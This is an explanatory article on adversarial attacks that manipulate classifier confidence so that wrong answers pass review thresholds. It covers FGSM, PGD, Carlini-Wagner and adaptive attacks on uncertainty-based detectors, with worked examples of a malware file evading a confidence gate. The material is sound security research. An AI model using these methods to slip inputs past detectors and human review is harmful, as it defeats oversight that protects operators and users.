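# Confidence manipulation attacks: how small input changes make detectors certain of wrong answers

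## Confidence scores, review thresholds and what an attacker can change

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, email or recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. A detector is a classifier built to find something specific, such as a tumour, a forged document or malicious software. Most current detectors are neural networks, which learn their parameters from labelled examples. With each label, they output a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the label is to be right. Operators act on high-confidence outputs directly and send low-confidence ones to a person or a slower check. A confidence manipulation attack deliberately changes an input to move the score, so that a wrong or suspicious case avoids review or a sound one is held up.

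*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) says that a diagnosis network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low, and that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently detect whether there is an obstacle ahead. General-purpose models are now used in a similar way. According to *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, confidence increasingly determines whether a system trusts an answer, defers it or shows it to a user.

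### From an input to an accepted answer

A neural network classifier ends in a layer that outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the largest pₖ, and the confidence score is usually that pₖ. With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the output is the first class with confidence 0.66. If the first logit rises to 4.0 and the others stay the same, confidence rises to 0.93 but the label does not change.

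In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) traced many overconfident outputs to the exponential in the softmax formula, because a small addition to a logit can greatly change the probabilities. They fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

A confidence gate compares the score κ(x) for input x with a threshold θ. The system outputs its label when κ(x) ≥ θ and otherwise abstains or calls a reviewer. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which describes a network with the reject option built into its training, traces the idea back to Chow in 1957. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) points out that users often pick the threshold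 that lets through the share of inputs they want to automate, then consult an expert about the rest or give no prediction.

That share is the coverage. The error rate among the accepted inputs is the selective risk:

selective risk = (inputs accepted and wrong) / (inputs accepted)

Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage, the share of inputs the model accepts, and the error rate on those inputs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ranked labelled examples by confidence and searched for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate met a target chosen by the user. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a target of 1% error gave a measured error of 0.92% with 78.6% of test images accepted. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error of 2% at nearly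 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the model's top five guesses.

Those are 2017 networks, but the guarantee still works the same way and still requires later inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker who edits inputs to get past the threshold breaks that condition.

### Calibration and ranking are different properties

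A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of success. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure of failure here is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and weights each gap by the bin's size:

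ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ)|

Guo and colleagues found that an older, small network's confidence was close to its accuracy, while a newer 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. They corrected much of this gap by fitting a single scaling parameter on held-out data. This correction also depends on later inputs resembling the held-out data.

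A gate needs a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The absolute values hardly matter, since the operator can put the threshold anywhere. AUROC measures this ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher than right ones. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It depends on both the ranking and the classifier's overall error rate.

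A detector can rank its predictions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it makes ten predictions with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, and the top seven are right and the bottom three are wrong. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.925 accepts only the seven right answers. But average confidence is 0.945, while accuracy is 0.70. With five equal-width bins, all ten predictions fall in the top bin and the ECE is 0.245, which is very high. An operator who read 0.90 as "right nine times in ten" and set the threshold there would accept all ten predictions, including the three wrong ones.

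If all ten answers had a confidence of 0.70, calibration would be perfect, but the gate would be useless because no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. In the table's third case, an attacker takes the original ten and raises the confidence of one wrong answer from 0.90 to 1.00 without changing its label.

| Case | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Result at a threshold of 0.925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
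| Original scores | 0.245 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 7 accepted, 0 wrong |
| All scores at 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.300 | none accepted |
| One wrong answer lifted to 1.00 | 0.255 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 8 accepted, 1 wrong |

Accuracy is 70% in every row. The attack barely changes the ECE but raises the AURC fivefold, so anyone who monitors only accuracy and calibration would probably miss the attack.

The size of that jump in AURC is somewhat suspect, though, because the measure gives much more weight to high-confidence errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites AURC as an average of errors, each weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions that score below it. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification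 Systems* that AURC counts high-confidence failures too heavily because it averages a risk that applies only to accepted cases. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors at each threshold by the total number of inputs before averaging. In the ten-prediction example, AUGRC roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.13. In their tests, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of competing confidence scores on five of six data sets.

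AURC's heavy weighting of confident mistakes has some merit for attack research, since overconfidence attacks produce exactly those mistakes. But an operator who wants to know how many bad cases got through needs the selective risk at the threshold in use, which a large AURC does not provide. Comparisons before and after an attack that keeps all labels fixed are more reliable than comparisons between classifiers, because accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when accuracy is equal, one set of scores beats another at every point of the ROC curve exactly when it does so at every point of the risk-coverage curve.

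### What the attacker may touch, and what the attacker knows

An experiment on attacks has to fix in advance what the attacker can do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a set S of allowed changes to each input. The most common choice caps the change to any single pixel or feature at ε, the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. Other budgets limit the total size of the change or the number of pixels changed. Results at different budgets, or with budgets measured in different ways, are not comparable.

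A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Black-box attackers have less access, though the amount varies by paper. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker can get only predicted labels from the target and crafts the changes on substitute models. The one in *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) also gets the probabilities from each query. Access affects how well an attack works. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacker and more than 64% against black-box or transferred attacks. The attack in the 2026 vision-language study needs white-box access, must be computed separately for each item, and does not transfer to other models.

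An attacker who also knows about the defence can mount an adaptive attack, which targets the specific detector or uncertainty measure in use. Defences should be judged against such attacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), summarising nearly a decade of attacks and defences, notes that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

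Most of the attacks in this literature descend from one formula. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training normally pushes down, for a model with parameters θ (a separate use of the letter from the gate's threshold), input x and correct label y. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction makes the loss larger:

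x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Each change is tiny, but they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε shifts the output by ε·m·n. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, the shift is 15. In the earlier example, a change of 2 in one logit was enough to raise the score from 0.66 to 0.93.

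Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α, and after each step a projection Π brings the result back inside the allowed set around the original input:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This conjecture has good experimental support but has not been proved.

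Nothing in either formula requires L to be the training loss. An attacker who wants to move confidence puts a confidence score or an uncertainty estimate in its place and climbs or descends as needed. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write the general problem in one line. If U is the uncertainty estimate and δ the change to the input, the attacker minimises

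γ · U(x + δ), with the size of δ held below ε

where γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack and γ = −1 an underconfidence attack.

### Which way to push, and whether to change the label

Two choices define the attacker's goal: whether the label changes, and whether confidence goes up or down.

| | Confidence goes up | Confidence goes down |
|---|---|---|
| **Label changes to a wrong one** | A new error passes the gate | A new error goes to review |
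| **Label stays the same** | An existing error or doubtful case passes the gate | A right answer goes to review |

The classic adversarial example changes the label, but when a review threshold is in place, this does the attacker little good unless confidence also ends up high. The bottom row holds the label-preserving attacks. Obadinma and colleagues explicitly require the predicted label to stay the same after the change. Such attacks leave accuracy unchanged, and they can also take less effort because the input never has to cross the boundary between two classes.

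Ledda and colleagues describe the two directions of attack in standard computer security terms. Raising confidence damages integrity, because people act on unsound outputs. In their example, police use a crowd-counting tool that undercounts in bad light. Officers would normally see a wide uncertainty interval and disregard the count, but if an attacker shrinks the interval, they trust it. Lowering confidence damages availability, because the system stops doing useful work on its own. A doctor who receives many scans marked uncertain spends time on cases that didn't need review. If a system refers 5% of 10,000 scans a day, reviewers see 500. If an attacker pushes another 10% of the scans below the threshold, reviewers see 1,500, even though the 10,000 scans contain no more tumours than before.

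An attacker can raise confidence on some inputs and lower it on others. Galil and El-Yaniv lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones, which attacks the ranking of answers by confidence. Whether an attack changes the answer may also matter less than it seems, at least for language models that state their confidence in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared attacks that were allowed to change the answer with attacks that were not, and found only minor differences in how much confidence changed.

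A model's owner can also manipulate confidence without changing any inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that an owner can choose parameters that lower confidence in a selected region of inputs while the labels stay correct. The owner could then, for instance, turn certain applicants away by claiming that the model was unsure. Hardening a confidence gate against altered inputs would not prevent this, so the model itself needs to be audited.

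Some inputs belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to a digit reader, or a disease that was absent from the training data. Researchers call these out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax cannot represent "none of these" because its outputs must add up to one over the known classes. Every label is therefore wrong, and abstaining is the only right response. An attacker doesn't need to target a particular label and only has to raise confidence in whichever class scores highest.

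*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks that raise a model's uncertainty and attacks that lower it. The model was a small Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of single values. Handwritten digits served as familiar inputs and letters in various typefaces as unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) was low for digits and higher for letters, so an entropy threshold separated them well. Small changes were enough to raise the entropy of digits. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder but also succeeded as larger changes were allowed, and after the attacks the threshold no longer separated the two groups. Because the network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism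 than about how large a change a large model would withstand.

### The assumption that attacks look uncertain

Using a confidence gate as a security measure means assuming that inputs that fool the classifier will also produce low confidence or high uncertainty. Designers had decent reasons to believe this.

Classifiers are usually less confident in their ordinary mistakes than in their correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, although the wrong predictions still had average confidences of 86%, 80% and 66%, respectively. Random noise, which was classified as a digit with 91% confidence, still scored below genuine digits about nine times in ten.

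Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel combinations. An adversarial change does not alter what the picture shows, so it presumably pushes the image off the manifold, where the network had no training data. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on this idea using two measures. The first estimates the local density of training data, which should expose an altered image that is far from the training examples of its new, wrong class. The second compares 50 runs of the network, each with a different random set of units switched off (a technique called dropout). They expected these runs to disagree when the image was close to the boundary between classes. They acknowledged that an image in a pocket of the wrong class, close to that class's examples and away from the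 boundary, would be hard to catch. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 85% to 93% on standard data sets, but the attacks in those tests were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

Physical attacks also gave some support. *APRICOT* (2019), which collected photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors, found dropout uncertainty useful for flagging the false detections. But many of these attacks had only partly worked: the patches failed to produce the class their makers wanted, which suggested that the detections lay near decision boundaries. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argued that an uncertainty measure at least makes the attacker's job harder, because the altered input must change the class without changing the uncertainty.

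As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM, at a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, fooled one type of network on 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers, even though they weren't trying for high confidence. Smith and Gal (2018), who were broadly sympathetic to uncertainty-based detection, explained why this happens in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. An attack that raises the probability of a wrong class lowers the other probabilities, and the entropy of the prediction falls with them. Smith and Gal favoured a more refined measure, mutual information, which captures how much the different dropout runs disagree. But mutual information can never exceed the entropy, so an attacker who gets the entropy close to zero gets the mutual information there too. Attackers would struggle to meet two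 goals at once only if those goals conflicted. For scores computed from the output probabilities, they conflict while the input is crossing the class boundary, but once it is well past, the same change to the input achieves both.

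## How an attack produces a confident wrong answer

The distance an input must move into the wrong class before the gate accepts it depends on the threshold. For a linear detector, a few lines of algebra give this distance exactly.

### The arithmetic for a linear detector

Take a malware detector that multiplies each feature xᵢ of a file by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

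A positive logit z means "malicious" and a negative one means "benign". The confidence in the predicted label is 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), so it depends only on how far z is from zero.

An attacker who may move every feature by at most ε adds a change δᵢ to each one, and the logit moves by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. No term can be larger than ε·|wᵢ|, which sets the limit:

|w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ| ≤ ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

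To make a file look as benign as possible, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε, which is the FGSM step. The score shifts less if some features are already at the end of their range.

Suppose the absolute weights sum to 100 and ε is 0.02, so the attacker can shift the logit by 2. The gate accepts a label at a confidence of 0.9 or higher, which corresponds to a logit of ±ln(0.9/0.1) = ±2.197. A malicious file that the detector flagged at +0.4 moves to −1.6. The label is now wrong, which would count as a successful attack in an ordinary robustness test, but the confidence in "benign" is only 0.83, so the file still goes to review. Another malicious file started at −0.4, so the detector had already mislabelled it, but with too little confidence for the gate to accept the label. The same shift moves it to −2.4, where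 the confidence is 0.917, so the gate accepts the wrong label and no reviewer sees the file.

| Logit before | Output before | Logit after | Output after | Smallest ε for acceptance as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | malicious, 0.95, accepted | +1.0 | malicious, 0.73, review | 0.052 |
| +0.4 | malicious, 0.60, review | −1.6 | benign, 0.83, review | 0.026 |
| −0.4 | benign, 0.60, review | −2.4 | benign, 0.917, accepted | 0.018 |

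The easiest targets are therefore malicious files that the detector already mislabels with low confidence. With this budget, the attacker can move a malicious file from review to acceptance only if its logit started between −2.197 and −0.197, where its label was already wrong. The attack also flips the labels of files that started between 0 and 2, but the gate stops all of them. Someone who measured only accuracy under attack would count the flipped files and miss the ones that moved from review to acceptance.

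Raising the threshold means the attack needs a larger perturbation, but it also reduces the detector's coverage. At a threshold of 0.99, the logit must reach 4.6, so the file at −0.4 needs an ε of 0.042 instead of 0.018. Each additional nine in the threshold raises the required logit by about 2.3.

Over a small enough change to its input, a deep network behaves almost linearly, with the gradient at the current input in place of the weights. PGD recomputes that gradient after every step. The reachable shift therefore differs between inputs, and a low-confidence mistake where the gradient is small could be harder to move than a correct answer where it is large. Where the shifts are similar in size, the order in the table still holds.

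### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

Many attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)

The solution lies on the boundary between classes or just beyond it. In a two-class detector the confidence there is barely above 0.5, so almost any gate would send the input to review. A maximum-confidence attack instead fixes the budget and goes as deep into a wrong class as that budget allows:

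maximise (highest score of a wrong class − score of the true class), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the linear example, the minimum-distance attacker moves each feature of the +0.4 file by just over 0.004, while the maximum-confidence attacker moves each by the full 0.02.

The second approach came early from computer security. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to evade several common types of classifier and tested the method on the detection of malicious PDF files. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey, describes their aim as high-confidence evasion with small changes. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) present a later extension from two classes to many. The attacker either maximises the gap above, allowing any wrong class, or pushes the input towards a particular wrong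 class.

Budgets are different for PDF files than for photographs because attackers usually only add content. Even with this restriction, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), attacks of this kind needed fewer than ten added keywords to evade a linear support vector machine, the same type of detector as in the example.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which became a standard test for image classifiers, has a separate setting for how far past the boundary the input should go. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe it as follows, with Z for the logits and t for the wrong class that the attacker has chosen:

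minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( highest logit other than Zₜ − Zₜ , −κ )

The loss ℓ falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once it exceeds that score by κ. Setting κ = 0 produces a low-confidence adversarial example that barely gets the target label, while a larger κ produces a high-confidence one. The constant c balances the two parts of the objective, and the attack finds it by binary search. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image ends up far from the original.

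If a gate's confidence threshold is published, an attacker can calculate the κ needed to pass it and use that value in the attack objective. When the target logit leads every other logit by at least κ and there are K classes, the softmax confidence is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−κ)). For two classes and a threshold of 0.9, the required κ is 2.197, as in the linear example. For ten classes, κ = 4.39 is enough in every case, and a smaller value is enough when only one or two other logits are close to the target's.

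The extra lead also helps an attack survive later processing. One of the defences that Carlini and Wagner tested blurs each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classification. On handwritten digits, the blur undid 80% of the low-confidence attacks, and attackers who ignored it when designing their attack had to distort the image three times as much for the wrong label to survive. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and attacked the whole, they needed no extra distortion. High confidence also helped attacks made for one detector fool another trained on different data. Their success rate rose from 84% to 98%, with 28% more distortion.

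### The dropout-variance episode

Since softmax confidence is so easy to push, designers looked for measures of doubt that an attacker would find harder to control. The best-known early case is the dropout half of the detector by Feinman and colleagues. It measures how much the outputs Fᵣ(x) scatter across the dropout runs:

U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖²

U is the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes. If half the runs give a two-class output of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9, U is 0.32. If half the runs put 0.99 on one class and the other half put 0.95 on the same class, U is 0.0008, whether or not that class is correct.

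Carlini and Wagner ran the detector with 30 passes per image and a threshold of 0.02. On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of the images altered by two simple attacks, FGSM and one that changes a few influential pixels, while flagging fewer than 1% of unaltered images. (Ledda and colleagues attribute the 96% to CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner report it for digits.) They then tried their own stronger attack without adapting it to the detector, which still caught 75% of the altered digits and 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

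Their first attempt at an adaptive attack failed. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose score rose with U, and set the optimiser to avoid both that class and the true one. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs. Gradient descent got stuck because U is computed from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c could balance U against the size of the change.

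For the second attempt, they dropped U from the objective. They drew several fixed networks, each with its own random set of units switched off, and summed the ordinary attack loss over all of them. If every one of these networks gives the target label, a new random one very probably will too, so the variance falls even though the attacker doesn't minimise it directly. This version evaded the detector 98% of the time.

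Evading this defence required larger changes to the images. On digits the average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point at which people notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They reasoned that an image which fools a network under any random setting must also fool networks the attacker has never seen. The defence had therefore made the white-box attack nearly as hard as a black-box one. Of their altered digits, 90% fooled a second model trained on different data, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised that to 98%.

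The 98% success rate was measured without a cap on the size of the change, so it isn't comparable with results at a fixed ε. An attacker who had to keep the digits looking untouched would have succeeded less often. That constraint may not apply in an automated pipeline, where nobody inspects an image that the gate has accepted, so a change that would be obvious to a reviewer may go unnoticed.

According to Ledda and colleagues, the variance grows at first during such an attack, because the dropout runs disagree while the label is changing from right to wrong. It shrinks again once the wrong class overtakes the others in every run. A minimum-distance attack stops near the peak in variance, so detection rates measured on such attacks overstate how well the detector would do against someone who keeps going. Ledda and colleagues also built attacks, against both dropout and ensembles, that ignore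 whether the label is right and avoid this peak.

The other half of the detector, a density score that estimates how close an image is to training examples of its predicted class, had a similar weakness. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the altered image had a higher density score than the original in 80% of cases, even when the attacker knew nothing of the detector. Feinman and colleagues had hoped that an altered image would move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it. When they followed a few digits through an iterated FGSM attack, the density for the original class fell with each step and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed.

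The density detector caught the researchers' unadapted attack on digits, so they worked in two phases. They first found an altered image that the classifier mislabeled, then adjusted it until its density score was better than that of half the training images. The average distance from the original image was 3.81, large enough that people could begin to see the change.

### High confidence and low uncertainty as one problem

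Carlini and Wagner got a low variance as a by-product of agreement. A year later, another group combined the two requirements in a single problem. That group had been more hopeful in an earlier paper, *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017), which studied Gaussian process classifiers. These predict a label from an input's similarity to the training examples and give a variance with each prediction. The group rejected any input whose variance or average prediction fell outside the range of 95% of the unaltered data. This rule worked fairly well against most attacks on a spam filter, gave mixed results in telling the digits 1 and 9 apart, and did poorly on 3 against 8 and on malware. None of these attacks tried to keep the variance normal, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers to later research.

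The later research came from the same group. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, define a high-confidence-low-uncertainty example as the solution to:

minimise ‖δ‖₂

such that confidence(x + δ) > 0.95

and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The attack makes the detector confident in the wrong class. It must leave the detector no more uncertain about the altered input than about the original. An uncertainty gate that would have accepted the original will therefore accept the altered version too, whatever threshold the operator has set.

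Their five tasks were small, each with two classes: spam against ordinary email, two pairs of digits, and two pairs of clothing items (trousers against ankle boots, sandals against sneakers). They fitted the Gaussian process to only 750 examples because the method scales badly. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the goal.

The second constraint barely increased the change the attacker had to make. For the digits 1 and 9, the average change was 0.053 per feature with or without it. For 3 and 8 it rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and for spam from 0.006 to 0.008. The altered images differed slightly with and without the constraint, so the group concluded that the model uses slightly different features for confidence and for uncertainty. For trousers and boots, however, both seemed to depend on the same features. That pair also needed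 by far the largest change, 0.194.

They computed all of this on the Gaussian process because its uncertainty is smooth, while that of a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly from one input to the next for gradients to be much use. They then tried the results on a Bayesian network. For comparison, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ set to 0.7, computed on an ordinary network. Under that attack, the Bayesian network's confidence was generally higher on the inputs it still classified correctly and its uncertainty was higher on its mistakes, as intended. Both patterns reversed with the high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples, where many mistakes had high confidence and low uncertainty, and some correct answers had low confidence.

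Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures cannot serve as a defence, because different Bayesian models learn similar ones. Five two-class tasks are thin support for such a broad claim. But the transfer result does undercut the hope that an estimator is safe when its gradients are too rough to follow, because the attacker in this experiment never needed those gradients.

### When attacked images outrank clean ones

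Researchers are still building detectors that rely on attacked images looking unusual. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines several signs of instability with a final classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty. The entropy of that classifier's output averaged 0.23 on clean images and between 1.12 and 1.45 on attacked ones. The whole system separated clean from PGD-attacked images with an AUROC of 94.2%. These figures come from five fixed types of attack, and the paper lists adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

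*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a detector of this general kind against both an ordinary and an adaptive attack. The study first measured plain softmax confidence on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with 500 test images per run and three runs per network. The attack was ordinary ten-step PGD, which did not separately optimize for confidence. When used to tell clean images from attacked ones, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255.

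At 0.023, the attacked image has higher confidence than a clean one about 98 times in 100, so a confidence gate would accept attacked images more readily than clean ones. On these figures, flagging suspiciously high scores would catch this particular attack very well. But the attacker could avoid that check by choosing a moderate κ, which would give the attacked images about the same confidence as ordinary correct predictions.

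Kalita and Singh's alternative was to check whether a prediction survives small, harmless edits. They applied six to each image: a rotation of two degrees, slight changes of brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. If S is the share of edits that leave the label unchanged and D is the average change in the top confidence, the consistency score is

C = ½ · S + ½ · (1 − D)

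Against ordinary PGD, this score had AUROCs of 0.829, 0.800 and 0.726 at the same three budgets, and it beat softmax confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. The distance that the edits moved an image in the network's last internal layer was a better detector, with AUROCs of 0.914, 0.936 and 0.888. Smoothing probably undoes part of the attacker's change, which makes the predicted label unstable. Adding noise alone doesn't do this, and a consistency score computed from just the noise edit dropped to an AUROC of 0.061 at the largest budget.

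The decline from 0.829 to 0.726 fits an inequality that Kalita and Singh prove. Call the lead of the top logit over the runner-up the margin γ, and let Δ be the vector of changes that an edit makes to the logits. An edit can change the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

If an edit moves the logits by a Euclidean distance of 3, a prediction with a margin above 4.24 cannot flip. κ controls the margin, so an attacker who sets it high enough also makes the wrong label stable, provided the edit's effect on the logits does not grow as fast as the margin.

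Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to derive a certificate that the six edits will very rarely change a label whose margin is above a threshold estimated from other images. In 84 runs on unattacked images, the error rate never exceeded its stated limit. But the certificate covers only stability, not correctness, so an attacker could also obtain it for a wrong answer by giving that answer a large enough margin.

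The adaptive attack adds the six edits to the attacker's objective. In the formula, y is the true label, ŷ is the current prediction for the altered image x′, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss:

maximise CE(x′, y) − λ · average over the edits of [ CE(edited x′, ŷ) + change in confidence ]

The first term pushes the image away from its true label. The second, with weight λ, rewards predictions that stay the same under the edits. The attack ran for 20 steps on four of the networks.

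| Budget | λ | Attacks that change the label | Clean against attacked, by consistency (AUROC) | Right against wrong among attacked images, by consistency | The same, by softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
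| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

At λ = 5, attacked images become more stable than clean ones and the detector fails, with an AUROC of 0.09 or lower. But hardly any of the attacked images still fool the classifier. Kalita and Singh interpret this to mean that an attacker using this objective can get a wrong label or a stable one, but seldom both.

The collapse in AUROC to 0.09 is less alarming than it looks, since over 90% of the "attacked" images at λ = 5 kept their original label. The detector misses these images, but most of them contain no error to detect. Because the AUROC is computed over the whole set, it is almost no guide to how well the detector handles the 6% that did get a wrong label.

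The rows at λ = 1 are more worrying. At 8/255, 86% of attacks still succeed, and the AUROC drops to 0.67. If we treat these averages as coming from a single experiment, the AUROC for the successful attacks must be between 0.62 and 0.78, whatever it is for the failed ones. So the attacker loses about one success in seven but faces only a mediocre detector.

### What the trade-off leaves to the defender

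The fall in success may reflect a real conflict between the two goals or just a poorly designed objective. There is good reason to suspect the objective. When the attack starts, the current prediction ŷ is usually correct, so the stability term rewards the attacker for making the correct label more stable. With λ = 5, this can easily outweigh the push to change that label. An attack could avoid this problem by changing the label before stabilising it, or by targeting the same wrong class for all the edited versions.

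Carlini and Wagner had used both techniques nine years earlier, the two phases against the density detector and the common target against dropout. The dropout detector caught 60% of the attacks made with their first objective and 2% of those made with their second, on the same networks. Kalita and Singh say that stronger objectives might break the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness. Until someone tries such objectives, the 6% and 9% are best read as the success rates of one attack.

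An added check probably still makes the attack somewhat harder. Against dropout, the better objective still had to move CIFAR-10 images about five times as far. This added difficulty helps the defender most when something other than the detector also limits the attacker, such as when a malicious file has to keep working or a printed patch has to fit on an object. It helps less with uploaded images that no person will look at. It also isn't guaranteed. In experiments by Grosse and colleagues, requiring low uncertainty made the attack almost no harder. A later proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification is another reason not to expect too much from an added check.

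A stability check is also a poor replacement for the confidence score on ordinary inputs. On the same 14 networks without an attack, consistency ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.904, against 0.920 for softmax, and across the study it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. It makes more sense as a second test for inputs that have already passed the confidence gate. The attacker then has to satisfy both tests, and the operator runs the extra passes only on inputs that the gate accepted. Learning from data how to weigh the two signals is difficult. For images with added noise, where confidence is also badly inflated, Kalita and Singh found that a combined score helped when they had labelled examples of that kind of noise, but raised AUROC by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images.

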